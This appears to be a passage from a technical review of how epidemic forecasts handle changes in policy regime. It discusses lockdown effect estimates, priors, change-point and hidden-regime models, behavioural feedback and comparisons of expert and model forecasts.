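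This result does not settle how much of the fall was voluntary. A lockdown works partly by keeping people at home, so mobility reflects both voluntary caution and the policy. An analysis that holds mobility fixed removes part of the lockdown's own effect, while one that ignores mobility may attribute the effect of voluntary caution to the lockdown. Bhatt and colleagues tried to separate these effects and estimated that lockdown cut R_t by 18.3% through reduced mobility. They give a 95% interval of 12.2% to 44.4%, but only an 89.6% probability that the effect was above zero. These figures are inconsistent, because a 95% interval entirely above zero implies a probability of at least 95%, and the lower limit may be missing a minus sign.

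### Were British infections already falling?

The timing of the British lockdowns has become a test of these arguments. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) estimated past infections from deaths, allowing the trend in infections to change at any time. It concluded that infections were probably falling before each lockdown, so earlier measures and people's own caution had probably been enough to bring them down. Flaxman's model could hardly have shown this for the first lockdown, because it allowed R_t to change only on the dates of measures. The paper also warns against treating a model's results as causal merely because the model represents a mechanism.

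The smooth curve has its own bias, because it makes a sudden fall in infections look gradual. In one simulated example, it put the peak about five days too early. People who die of COVID-19 are also mostly old or ill, and many of them may have started to avoid contact before everyone else. Random surveys provide stronger evidence that infections peaked before the lockdowns. One of them asked people with antibodies when their symptoms began. Neither objection to the death-based curve applies to that survey, although people may misremember dates or confuse COVID-19 with another illness.

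Lockdowns may have saved many lives by making infections fall faster, even if infections were already falling. *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of `Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) makes this point about early 2021, when deaths in the British lockdown fell by about 28% a week, and compares this with a hypothetical fall of 10% a week. Starting from 1,000 deaths in the first week, the total over ten weeks would be about 3,400 at the faster rate and 6,500 at the slower one. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the lockdown, so the comparison illustrates the point but does not estimate how many lives were saved.

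The 41-country estimates similarly suggest that a stay-at-home order can speed up the decline in infections even if it isn't needed to bring R_t below 1. With about five days between infections, cases of infection fall by about 18% a week when R_t is 0.87 and by about 33% when it is 0.75. An order that cuts R_t by only 13% would therefore nearly double the rate of decline.

*Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates the combined effect of each set of measures, rather than the effect of each measure separately, by comparing the observed R_t with what it would have been without those measures. The researchers chose this approach because measures interact, and because immunity, new variants and the seasons also change transmission over a long epidemic. Estimates of combined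 effects are easier to defend, but they are less useful to a government considering an untried combination.

### Turning an estimate into a prior

A government that is considering a closure of schools and universities can start from the 41-country estimate of 38%, with an interval of 16% to 54%. As a multiplier on R_t, the median is 0.62, and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.84. On the log scale, the standard deviation is

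(ln 0.84 − ln 0.46) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.154

This prediction interval can serve as the prior for the policy multiplier. An interval for the average effect across countries would be unsuitable, because it becomes very narrow with enough countries, but the government needs to know the effect in one country, which may be far from the average.

Even the prediction interval covers only another country like those in the data, in the first half of 2020. The prior for a new decision should also allow for errors in the form of the model and for changed circumstances. If these sources of error are independent, their variances add:

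σ²_prior = σ²_average + σ²_countries + σ²_model + σ²_circumstances

The table assumes standard deviations of 0.05 for the average, 0.146 for differences between countries, 0.1 for the form of the model and 0.2 for changed circumstances. The split of the published 0.154 into the first two values is invented, and the last two are illustrative judgements. The final column assumes that R_t is now 1.4, with a log standard deviation of 0.05.

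| Uncertainty included in the prior | Log standard deviation | 95% interval for the cut in R_t | Chance that closures bring R_t below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect only | 0.05 | 32% to 44% | 98% |
| Also differences between countries | 0.154 | 16% to 54% | 81% |
| Also the form of the model | 0.184 | 11% to 57% | 77% |
| Also changed circumstances | 0.272 | −6% to 64% | 70% |

The last prior is about 1.8 times as wide as the published interval on the log scale, and more than five times as wide as one based on the average effect alone. The right factor varies from case to case. A prior for a neighbouring country facing the same virus a month later might need to be only slightly wider than the published interval, while one for a country facing a new disease would need a much larger allowance for changed circumstances. Forecasters have to set that allowance by judgement or by comparing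 different periods. Such a comparison became possible once *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) had studied Europe's second wave.

Known differences should move the centre of the prior as well as widen it. Brauner and colleagues recommend using expert judgement to adjust their estimates to local conditions. For example, they expect closing schools and universities to have less effect in a country with an older population. Sharma and colleagues note that each estimate is an average over the situations in which governments used the measure. Mask mandates in their data came only when several other measures were already in force, so the data can't be used to estimate the effect of a mandate alone. The estimates are also for imposing measures, and lifting a measure may not undo its effect, because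 schools, for instance, can reopen with smaller classes.

A package of measures needs one joint prior for all its effects. If a forecaster treated the published intervals for gatherings of 10, most nonessential businesses, schools and universities, and stay-at-home orders as independent, the combined cut would have an interval of about 57% to 88%. The study's interval for the full package is 67% to 85%, because the data determine the total more precisely than combining the separate intervals in this way would. Joint draws of all the effects preserve this information. The forecaster can then apply one allowance for changed circumstances to the whole package, since whatever makes people less willing to comply with one measure will probably weaken the others too.

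## What happens to the forecast when the policy regime changes?

The school-closure prior in the last example included a guessed allowance for changed circumstances. This allowance matters most when a new policy begins a new regime, because estimates that were correct for the old regime may then be wrong. The forecaster has to work out which parts of the model still hold.

### Four changes that can coincide

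Ignoring delays, two equations separate the things that may change:

R_t = R_0 × c_t × v_t × k_t × S_t/N

reported cases = ρ_t × infections

Here c_t is the effect of the rules on transmission, v_t is the effect of voluntary behaviour, and k_t is how contagious the current variant is compared with the original. S_t/N is the share of people still susceptible, and ρ_t is the reporting fraction. A lockdown lowers c_t. Voluntary caution may lower v_t before the lockdown starts, and v_t may rise again as people tire of staying at home. A new variant may happen to arrive in the same week. The government may also close test centres or limit tests to hospital patients, which lowers ρ_t without preventing any infections.

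Suppose R_t stays at 1.1 while a new testing policy gradually halves the reporting fraction over four generations of infection. About 2% of infected people still go to hospital.

| Generation | Reporting fraction | Infections | Reported cases | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 34% | 11,000 | 3,700 | 220 |
| 2 | 28% | 12,100 | 3,420 | 242 |
| 3 | 24% | 13,310 | 3,170 | 266 |
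| 4 | 20% | 14,640 | 2,930 | 293 |

Infections rise by 46% while reported cases fall by 27%. A forecaster who assumes constant reporting will estimate an R_t of 0.92 and expect about 2,140 reported cases four generations later. If the reporting fraction then stays at 20%, there will be about 4,290. The forecaster can detect the error from hospital admissions, as long as the rules for admission have not changed too.

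The observation model therefore has to depend on the policy. Memon and colleagues write it as

o_t ~ Ω(o_t | x_t, a_(t−1))

where o_t is the data, x_t the latent state and a_(t−1) the policy in the previous period. Most models leave out the last term, and so assume that the same infections would produce the same data under any policy.

Self-reports can also overstate compliance. Memon and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya in which only 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90% did not. In their simulation, an authority that trusted such reports overestimated compliance, so it acted too weakly and took longer to bring the reproduction number below 1.

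### What each model predicts beyond the last data point

Models that fit past changes in transmission equally well can predict very different futures. The simplest lets R_t drift. In their study of Europe's second wave, Sharma and colleagues combined such a drift with the effects of policies:

R_t = R_0 × Π_i exp(−β_i x_(i,t)) × exp(z_t)

The first two factors have the same form as in the earlier regression of R_t on policies, where β_i is the strength of measure i, not a transmission rate. R_0 here is the reproduction number at the start of August 2020 with no measures in force. The last factor introduces z_t, a random walk that takes a new normally distributed step each week. For past weeks, the random walk serves as the transmission noise described earlier. For future weeks, its central prediction is no change, and the interval around it widens with the square root of time. If R_t is 1.1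 and each weekly step has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale, the 95% interval for R_t eight weeks from now is 0.63 to 1.91. The random walk does not depend on policy, so a lockdown starting tomorrow could move the centre of the forecast only through the policy term.

A second kind of model holds the transmission rate constant between change points. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) fits one to reported cases in Germany. It uses an SIR model, which has no exposed group, with a spreading rate λ (the β of the SEIR model) and a recovery rate μ. The German government tightened its measures in three stages, around 9, 16 and 23 March 2020. The researchers centred their priors for the three change points on those dates, with a standard deviation of three days for the first and one day for the others. They expected each change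 to roughly halve λ, but made the priors for λ wide enough to allow an increase.

| Estimated start | Measures at about that time | λ per day | Growth in infections per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first change | None | 0.43 | 30% |
| 7 March | Large events cancelled | 0.25 | 12% |
| 16 March | Schools and many shops closed | 0.15 | 2% |
| 24 March | Contact ban | 0.09 | −3% |

Beyond the last data point, this model keeps λ at its latest value unless the forecaster adds another change point. Over 60 days, growth of 2% a day multiplies infections by about 3.3, and a decline of 3% a day cuts them to about a sixth, so a forecaster who left out the contact ban would have been wrong by a factor of 20. By 1 April, Dehning and colleagues had evidence for the first two changes and had predicted the third, the contact ban, which later data supported. They recommend using the estimated effects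 of past change points as priors for new ones.

The estimated dates depend on the method. *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models* (Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues, 2021) uses estimated dates of symptom onset and estimates the change points from the data. It finds that infections switched from strong growth to decline between 9 and 13 March, before the schools closed, and that the decline steepened in late March. In Dehning's model, infections were still growing until the contact ban. If Germany lifted the ban, a forecaster would expect renewed growth based on Dehning's estimates, but perhaps only a slower decline based on Küchenhoff's. Dehning and colleagues got consistent results with wider priors on the dates, so the priors alone probably don't explain the disagreement. The treatment of delays may matter more, since Dehning's model uses a single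 delay between infection and report, and any error in that delay shifts every change point.

The third kind of model also predicts when the next change will come. Aschermayr, Kalogeropoulos and Demiris (2026), in *Semi-Markov Models with Particle-Based Bayesian Inference for Epidemics*, let transmission jump between a few hidden regimes, each with its own rate. With s_t for the regime and d_t for the number of days it has left, the rules are:

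if d_(t−1) > 0: s_t = s_(t−1) and d_t = d_(t−1) − 1

if d_(t−1) = 0: s_t ~ f(· | s_(t−1)) and d_t ~ h(· | s_t)

The counter of days left in the current regime falls by one each day. When it reaches zero, the model draws a new regime from f and a new duration from h, a negative binomial distribution. An ordinary hidden Markov model has no counter, and the regime has the same chance of ending every day.

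Suppose a regime lasts 30 days on average. In the ordinary model, the chance that it ends within the next week is 21%, whether it began five or 35 days ago. If durations instead have a standard deviation of six days, the chance is well under 1% after five days and about 86% after 35. The second assumption is more realistic for lockdowns, because governments seldom lift them in the first week.

Aschermayr and colleagues used particle methods to fit the model to about 600 days of British cases and deaths. Four regimes were enough, and one of those covered only the start of the epidemic. Given the estimated infectious period of about 4.4 days, the other three correspond to reproduction numbers of roughly 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0 in a fully susceptible population. Weekly forecasts were better when the model used cases as well as deaths, with a cumulative log score of −1,845, compared with −1,985 for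 deaths alone (higher is better). But since most regimes last longer than a week, these forecasts mostly test whether the model has identified the current regime and only weakly test whether it can predict the next one.

The estimated regimes also depend on the reporting fraction and the IFR, which the researchers took from other research, and on vaccine efficacy, which they fixed at 50% with a delay of 45 days. After vaccinations began, the model moved to regimes with higher transmission, which the researchers link to factors such as more contagious variants. An error in the assumed efficacy could also explain part of the shift. If it is too high, the model removes too many people from the susceptible group and needs a higher transmission rate to match the same cases.

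The table compares the three approaches for a country where R_t is 1.1 and a lockdown starts next week. The change-point row assumes that the lockdown halves R_t, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. The chances in the last row are invented.

| Model | R_t eight weeks from now | What the lockdown changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Median 1.1, 95% interval 0.63 to 1.91 | Nothing, without a policy term |
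| Dated change point | Median 0.55, 95% interval 0.21 to 1.47 | The centre and width, through the prior |
| Hidden regimes | 35% chance of 0.8, 40% of 1.1, 25% of 2.0 | Nothing, unless regimes depend on policy |

Only the change-point model gives a conditional forecast, and that forecast comes entirely from the prior. The hidden-regime model gives an unconditional forecast, based on how regimes have followed each other in the past. Aschermayr and colleagues suggest linking regime durations to observed variables, which could help estimate the timing and persistence of lockdowns, but leave this for later work. Even then, the model could only return to regimes like those it had already estimated.

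### Detecting a change that has already happened

In Germany, the reporting delay was about 11 days and each change took about three days to complete, so the effect of a measure became visible after roughly two weeks. Dehning and colleagues warn that a government lifting restrictions would see almost no sign of renewed growth for that long.

Statistical smoothing adds to the delay. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference*, simulated 100 epidemics in which R_t changed abruptly, then measured how long each method took to estimate that R_t had crossed 1. EpiEstim, a standard method that assumes R_t is constant within a sliding window, had a median delay of six time steps. EpiNow2, which assumes that R_t changes smoothly, took eight. Their own neural network took one, although its average error in R_t was slightly larger than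 the other two methods'. The simulated counts had no reporting delay, so with real data these delays would add to the two weeks.

A fast method is also more likely to mistake noise for a change. *Online FDR Controlling Procedures for Statistical SIS Model* (Hwang and Park, 2026) addresses this using a model with three hidden states, for falling, steady and rising transmission. The method tests at each step whether transmission is rising and limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

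Cases can also fall temporarily while R_t stays above 1. In one of Dehning's simulated scenarios, λ drops from 0.41 to about 0.21 while μ is 0.12. If the drop is sudden, daily infections halve at once, because each infectious person now infects half as many people a day. But λ is still larger than μ, so infections then grow by about 9% a day and return to their old level after about eight days. A forecaster who extrapolated the initial fall would wrongly predict that the epidemic was going to end.

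Even perfect detection would not reveal the next change, which may depend on a cabinet meeting or a variant that nobody has sequenced yet.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change how they make decisions when their circumstances change. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) applies this argument to epidemics.

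Suppose R_0 is 2. When infections are high, frightened people cut transmission by 30%, so R_t is 1.4. A lockdown lowers it further, to 0.8. After two months infections are low, and the government considers lifting the lockdown. If people have relaxed because infections are low, R_t will rise to nearly 2 without the lockdown, and infections will grow about 16-fold in four generations. A forecaster who only reverses the estimated effect of the lockdown will predict an R_t of 1.4 and about fourfold growth. Some of the caution will return as infections rise, so 16-fold may prove too high.

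Bisin and Moro build this reaction into a simulated city of 26,600 people, who move between homes, workplaces or schools, and public places. The share of people willing to go out in public is

α(I) = (I_min / I)^(1−φ)

when the infected share I is above a threshold I_min, and 1 otherwise. With their values of 0.1% for I_min and 0.88 for φ, about 24% of people stay away when 1% of the population is infected, and about 42% do when 10% is. Firms and schools react in a similar way. Without any lockdown, these reactions reduced the peak share of people infected at the same time from 45% to 32%, and the total ever infected from 89% to 77%.

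Bisin and Moro then consider a policymaker who ignores these reactions and sets the lockdown so that hospitals don't run out of capacity. The lockdown is stricter than necessary because people were already staying at home, and some hospital capacity goes unused. After reopening, demand may exceed hospital capacity. One likely reason is that fewer people than planned became immune during the lockdown.

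The critique also applies to Bisin and Moro's own model. Their formula describes how people reacted but doesn't explain why, and they took its parameters from an earlier study of COVID-19. If the government started paying people to stay at home, or the public grew tired of warnings, φ could change too. The behavioural response is more stable than a fixed contact rate, but the forecaster still has to judge how stable it is.

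### When transmission responds to deaths

A simpler way to model behaviour is to make transmission fall as deaths rise. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, compare several versions, including

β(t) = β_0 × exp(−ζ × daily deaths)

where ζ measures how strongly people respond. They fitted their models to deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. The best-performing version fitted better than a model with constant transmission in 18 of the 20 places, the exceptions being Iowa and New York.

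The constant model, which ignores behaviour, underestimated R_0 by a median of 1.26 compared with the behavioural model and overestimated the total share infected by a median of 3 percentage points. A constant rate averages over the early weeks, when people behaved normally, and the later weeks, when they were cautious. It therefore understates how fast the virus spreads at first and omits the caution that later slows it. The constant model made the same two errors on simulated epidemics with known parameters.

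Behavioural feedback also changes what a policy does in the forecast. While most people are still susceptible, deaths tend to rise until caution brings R_t down to 1. In the formula above, this happens at

daily deaths = ln(R_0 × S/N) / ζ

Suppose R_0 × S/N is 2 and ζ is 0.02. Deaths then level off at about 35 a day. If a policy cuts β_0 by 25%, they level off at about 20. A model without feedback would predict that R_t falls from 2 to 1.5 and that the epidemic keeps growing exponentially. The behavioural forecast is probably more realistic, but its level depends on ζ. Halving ζ to 0.01 doubles the two daily death figures to about 69 and 41.

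Nobody can measure ζ directly. Pant and colleagues gave it a uniform prior from 0 to 0.05. At the upper limit, 10 deaths a day would cut transmission by 39% and 50 deaths a day would cut it by 92%. Because the formula uses the number of deaths rather than deaths per person, the same ζ and death rate produce a larger cut in a large state than in a small one. The forecaster also has to assume what people respond to, such as deaths, full hospitals or the news, and whether the response weakens over time.

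A more serious problem for policy forecasts is that ζ combines voluntary caution with government orders. In spring 2020, deaths rose at about the same time as states issued stay-at-home orders, and the model has no separate term for the orders. A good fit therefore can't show what would happen if a state lifted its order while deaths were still high. Forecasting that would require a separate policy effect and a prior for how much voluntary caution would remain.

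Data on people's movements can replace some of these assumptions, at least for the present. The model in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* tracked COVID-19 in Austin, Texas, and its forecasts became much more uncertain when the researchers removed the mobility data. But mobility two months from now is unknown. The model in *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* held mobility, indoor contacts and reporting rates at their latest values throughout each forecast. This is reasonable for a week ahead, but over two months it amounts to assuming that the policy regime will not change.

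### Europe's second wave

Europe's second wave shows how much the effect of the same measures can change within a year. Sharma and colleagues collected the dates of 17 kinds of measure used in 114 regions of seven countries between August 2020 and January 2021. The table compares their estimates with those from the first wave, including the 41-country estimate for schools and universities.

| | First wave | Second wave |
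|---|---|---|
| Average highest R_t | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Average lowest R_t | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cut from the strictest measures each place used | 76% to 82% | 56% |
| Cut from all the measures studied | 77% to 82% | 66% |
| Cut from closing schools and universities | 38% | 7% |

Sharma and colleagues think the main reason is that daily life had already become safer. By the second wave, schools had smaller groups, better ventilation and regular testing, so closing them prevented fewer infections. In British surveys, about two thirds of people said they avoided crowded places from August 2020 onwards, compared with 14% on 1 March 2020. Lower compliance may also have contributed, though this seems more relevant to rules for individuals than to closures. School closures in the first wave may have frightened people into being more careful, and this effect had probably weakened by autumn.

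The second-wave estimate of 7% (95% interval 4% to 10%) tests the school-closure prior from the previous example. It falls outside the published first-wave prediction interval of 16% to 54% and, on the log scale, is 2.6 standard deviations from the first-wave median. With the allowances for model error and changed circumstances, the interval was −6% to 64%, which includes the new estimate and puts it 1.5 standard deviations from the median. A forecaster in autumn 2020 would have needed allowances of about that size.

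The lowest R_t differed much less between waves than the percentage cuts did. Applying the first-wave cut of 76% to 82% to the second-wave peak of 1.7 would give an R_t of 0.31 to 0.41, but the lowest values averaged 0.7. People presumably had a similar number of risky contacts under the strictest rules in both waves, but started from different levels. For a very strict policy, a forecaster should therefore compare the predicted R_t with the R_t reached under similar policies before, in case the multiplier includes the effect of precautions that people have already taken.

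Sharma and colleagues also tested the first-wave and second-wave estimates against third-wave data from six countries, covering January to May 2021. When governments introduced or lifted measures, the first-wave estimates overstated the change in R_t by 18 percentage points on average, and the second-wave estimates by 2. A more contagious variant was spreading at the time and could have distorted the comparison, but the result still supports using data from the most similar regime rather than the most dramatic one.

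### Policies that react to the epidemic

The forecasts so far have assumed a fixed schedule, such as a lockdown from 1 March. Governments often react to the data instead, and a forecaster can model this by making the policy a rule. In Memon and colleagues' notation,

a_t ~ π(· | h_t)

where h_t summarises all the data and policies up to time t. A simple rule might be to lock down when reported cases exceed 1,000 a day and to reopen when they fall below 300. To forecast under such a rule, the modeller repeats these steps for each draw from the posterior:

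1. Simulate a week of infections under the current policy.
2. Simulate the reports that officials would see, with the usual delays and missing cases.
3. Apply the rule to those reports to set the policy for the next week.

The rule has to use the simulated reports, not the true infections, which officials never see. Suppose R_t is 1.5 and a generation lasts five days, so infections double about every 8.5 days. If the reporting fraction halves before the epidemic reaches the threshold, the lockdown starts about 8.5 days later, when there are twice as many infections. A model that applied the rule to true infections would leave out this delay.

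A rule also moves uncertainty from the number of infections to the timing of the lockdown. Suppose a country has 1,000 infections in the current generation, and R_t without a lockdown is either 1.2 or 1.5. If a lockdown is due after eight generations, there will be either 4,300 or 25,600 infections per generation by then. If the government instead locks down once infections pass 5,000 per generation, there will be about 5,100 in either case, but the lockdown will come after either nine generations or four. A hospital manager has much less to worry about under the rule, but a restaurant owner can't tell whether the lockdown is three weeks away or more than six.

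Bisin and Moro simulated several rules based on the share of the population infected:

| Rule | Peak share infected at one time | Total share infected |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 32% | 77% |
| Lock down at 10%, reopen at 10% | 16% | 71% |
| Lock down at 5%, reopen at 5% | 15% | 72% |
| Lock down at 10%, reopen at 5% | 16% | 68% |
| Lock down at 5%, reopen at 2% | 10% | 64% |

Locking down earlier helped little if the city also reopened early. When both thresholds were 5% infected, so few people had become immune by the reopening that the second wave was larger than the first. Waiting to reopen until infections fell to 2% reduced the second wave to about 5% of the population, though this still led to another lockdown and a small third wave. These figures come from a stylised city where officials know the infected share exactly, so the ranking of the rules is more useful than the percentages.

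Comparing whole rules in this way avoids the problem that Wood and colleagues identified, in which mild epidemics make inaction look effective. The modeller applies the same rule to both mild and severe simulated epidemics, then compares the results with those of another rule. The forecast still holds only if the government follows the rule. If ministers often hesitate for a week, the modeller should include that delay.

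### Testing a learned world model

In AI research, a world model is a simulator that a system learns from data and uses to plan. Memon and colleagues argue that epidemiology needs world models that include latent infections, data that depend on policy, and behaviour that responds to both. They tested a version on all 50 US states, starting from 5 September 2022. The simulator was a language model fine-tuned on COVID-19 data to predict the following week's trend in hospitalisations as one of five categories. Two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-7B, proposed policies for six weeks, and the simulator estimated the outcomes.

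| Source of the policies | Match with real policies | Fall in hospitalisations over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Real policies | 100% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 30.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen-7B, instructions revised after simulated results | 49.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 42.2% | 46.1% |

The results are weak evidence that the proposed policies would have worked better than the real ones. The 37.1% was observed in the states, while the other figures come from the simulator. If the simulated figures are too optimistic by about ten percentage points, the advantage disappears. Running the real policies through the same simulator would give a fairer baseline.

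Another problem is that optimising a policy against the simulator may select one that scores well only because of the simulator's errors. The match with real policies doesn't resolve this, because it measures how well a language model imitates state governments, and a policy that improved on theirs would have to differ from theirs. The simulator may also have absorbed the confounding described earlier, since it was trained on records in which governments reacted to the epidemic. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the latent states are hard to identify and that the field needs to evaluate counterfactual validity and policy effectiveness as well as forecasting accuracy.

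### What experts can supply when there are no data

Experts can start by saying which past regime an upcoming one most resembles. In the school example, a forecaster could ask head teachers and public health officials whether schools still have the precautions of late 2020. The 7% estimate is the better starting point if most schools do, and the 38% estimate is better if few do. Sharma and colleagues expect effects between the two if precautions are partly relaxed.

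Experts can also estimate each of the four changes separately. A virologist, for example, can judge the chance of a new variant, and a laboratory manager can judge how many tests the new rules will allow. Suppose R_t is 1.3, with a log standard deviation of 0.05, and the experts give these answers:

- The new rules will multiply R_t by 0.75, with a log standard deviation of 0.15.
- People will relax some of their own precautions, which will multiply it by 1.05, with a log standard deviation of 0.1.
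- There is a 20% chance that a new variant will take over and multiply it by 1.4.
- The reporting fraction will fall from 25% to 18%.

If the forecaster considers only the rules, the median R_t is 0.98 and the chance that it is below 1 is 56%. With the change in behaviour, the median is 1.02 and the chance is 45%. If the variant takes over, the median is 1.43 and the chance is about 3%. Weighting the last two cases by 80% and 20% gives an overall chance of 37%, so a forecaster who asked an expert only about the rules could be too optimistic even if the expert's answer was correct.

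The reporting fraction doesn't affect R_t, but forecasters need it to interpret the first data. If infections stay level, the change in testing alone will reduce reported cases by 28%. A forecaster who has the laboratory manager's estimate will not mistake this for a drop in infections.

The forecast depends mostly on these judgements until cases begin to reflect the new regime, which took about two weeks in Germany. Local knowledge also helps during that time. Dehning and colleagues note, for example, that Germans may have changed their behaviour over the Easter holidays, and that only people who know a country well can add such details to its model. The forecaster should record the experts' estimates before the policy starts, along with the hospital admissions they imply for the third and fourth weeks. If admissions differ sharply from those figures, the forecaster can use the separate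 estimates to decide which assumptions to check first.

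## Does expert judgement make epidemic forecasts more accurate?

In the first weeks of a new policy, a forecast depends mostly on what experts believe, so the accuracy of those beliefs matters a great deal. Since 2020, researchers have compared people's forecasts with those of models, averaged the two, and fed people's predictions into models. One team has fitted an epidemic model to both surveillance data and human forecasts. Most of the tests were done during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the forecasters ranged from professional epidemiologists to anyone who signed up on a website.

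### Forecasting before there are enough data

Judgement should be most useful at the start of an outbreak, when there is little data to fit models to. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of infectious disease modellers in the United States, run between 18 February and 11 May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, 15 to 22 in any one week. McAndrew and Reich combined their answers in a linear pool with equal weights.

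In five of the surveys, the experts predicted how many COVID-19 deaths the country would report by the end of 2020. The median of the pooled forecast ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, well below the eventual count of 336,802, but all five intervals contained it (90% intervals in the first four surveys and an 80% interval in the last). In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pooled forecast put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. Later that month, a computational model that the federal government used predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

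The intervals were very wide. The lower limit in the first survey was 6,000 deaths, and the upper limit on 30 March was 1.7 million. That width was probably appropriate, since nobody knew what governments or the public would do, but it meant a hospital planner could rule out very little.

The experts also predicted how many cases would be reported by the end of each week. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was 51% too low on average. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%. McAndrew and Reich began sending the experts weekly feedback in March, which may have helped, though slower growth in April also made the next week easier to predict. All thirteen 90% intervals contained the true number. McAndrew and Reich take this as a sign that the intervals may have been too wide. This is weak evidence, because if the weeks were independent, thirteen well-calibrated intervals would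 all contain the true number about 25% of the time (0.9¹³).

The experts did much worse at estimating the share of infections detected as cases, which can't be observed directly. From March to late April, the pool's median for this share was between 6% and 16%. Three of four estimates that modellers made in early 2021 implied far more infections, and some put the detected share in early March as low as 0.1%. With 1,000 reported cases, a share of 10% means 10,000 infections and a share of 0.1% means a million. If infections double every three days, a forecaster who believes there are 10,000 when there are a million is about 20 days behind the epidemic. The later estimates are also very uncertain. The simulations by Perkins and colleagues described earlier imply a share of about 1.4% on 12 March, which is between the experts' median and the lowest of the later estimates.

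The experts' estimates were close to those of computational models published at the time, and McAndrew and Reich suggest that the experts may have relied on these models. Weekly feedback could not correct the error in the experts' estimates, although it may have helped them forecast reported cases.

Pooling the experts' forecasts protected against bad individual ones. In the first five surveys, the typical expert predicted weekly cases less accurately than an "unskilled" forecaster, who spreads the probability evenly over the range of the experts' answers. The pool was seldom the best forecast for a question, but it ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions. Giving more weight to experts with better records didn't significantly improve the pool, because an expert who did well in one survey often did badly in the next.

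### Cases and deaths

By the autumn of 2020, models had months of data, which made them harder for human forecasters to beat. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected human forecasts for 21 weeks from October 2020. Each week, volunteers used a web application to set the median and width of their forecasts for cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The researchers averaged the volunteers' percentiles into a crowd forecast and compared it with an ensemble of about five models from other teams and with two simple models of their own.

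The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead. Each figure is the average WIS divided by the ensemble's average WIS, so a figure below 1 means a better forecast than the ensemble.

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1 | 1 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model with constant R_t | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that predicts deaths from cases | not used | 1.22 |

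At every horizon, the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than the ensemble's for cases but less accurate for deaths. A likely reason for the result on deaths is that most people who will die in the next two weeks are already in the case counts. A computer can reliably estimate those deaths, including how much the delay between a reported case and death varies, while a person has to judge this intuitively. The model that predicts deaths from cases was more accurate than the crowd at one and two weeks but not at three and four, when deaths depend more on cases not yet reported.

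New cases depend more on what people and governments do next. In Germany, cases stopped growing in November 2020, around the time of a partial lockdown and a tightening of the rules for testing. None of the forecasts predicted the turn. Afterwards, the crowd adjusted fastest and the ensemble slowest, and the crowd was also quickest after a similar turn in Poland. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the German forecasts may have benefited from people's knowledge of the lockdown and the testing rules. A model fitted under the old policy will miss this sort of change, which supports using judgement when a policy changes, although two turning points are very little evidence.

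The crowd was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the number of cases only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. If the errors were roughly normal, the intervals needed to be about 2.2 times as wide at two weeks and 3.3 times as wide at four. The crowd forecast averaged percentiles, which hides disagreement between forecasters, and this may explain part of the contrast with the American surveys, which used a linear pool.

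Familiarity with the disease may matter too. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which people beat models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than the models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a virus that was new to the region. The flu forecasters could learn from past seasons, but experts forecasting the effects of an untried policy have less past evidence to use, as they did with chikungunya.

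### Knowledge that isn't in the data

Some experts know things about an outbreak that no dataset contains, such as which roads have flooded or where fighting has driven out health workers. Munday, Rosello and colleagues tested the value of this knowledge near the end of the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, 2025). They held 40 interviews with 15 experts, mostly from the World Health Organization and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. About half of the interviews were with people who were in the outbreak area or had been there in the previous two weeks.

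Each month, the experts forecast cases in particular health zones using the roulette method, with 20 chips worth 5% each. The researchers converted the answers into probabilities that a zone would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases in the next month. They compared these with forecasts from two models fitted to the previous 60 days of data. One model let infection spread only between neighbouring zones. The other was a gravity model, in which spread between two zones increases with their populations and decreases with the distance between them.

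The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Overall, the experts' average forecast scored about as well as the models. For the threshold of two cases, the gravity model had the best overall score of any forecaster, human or computer.

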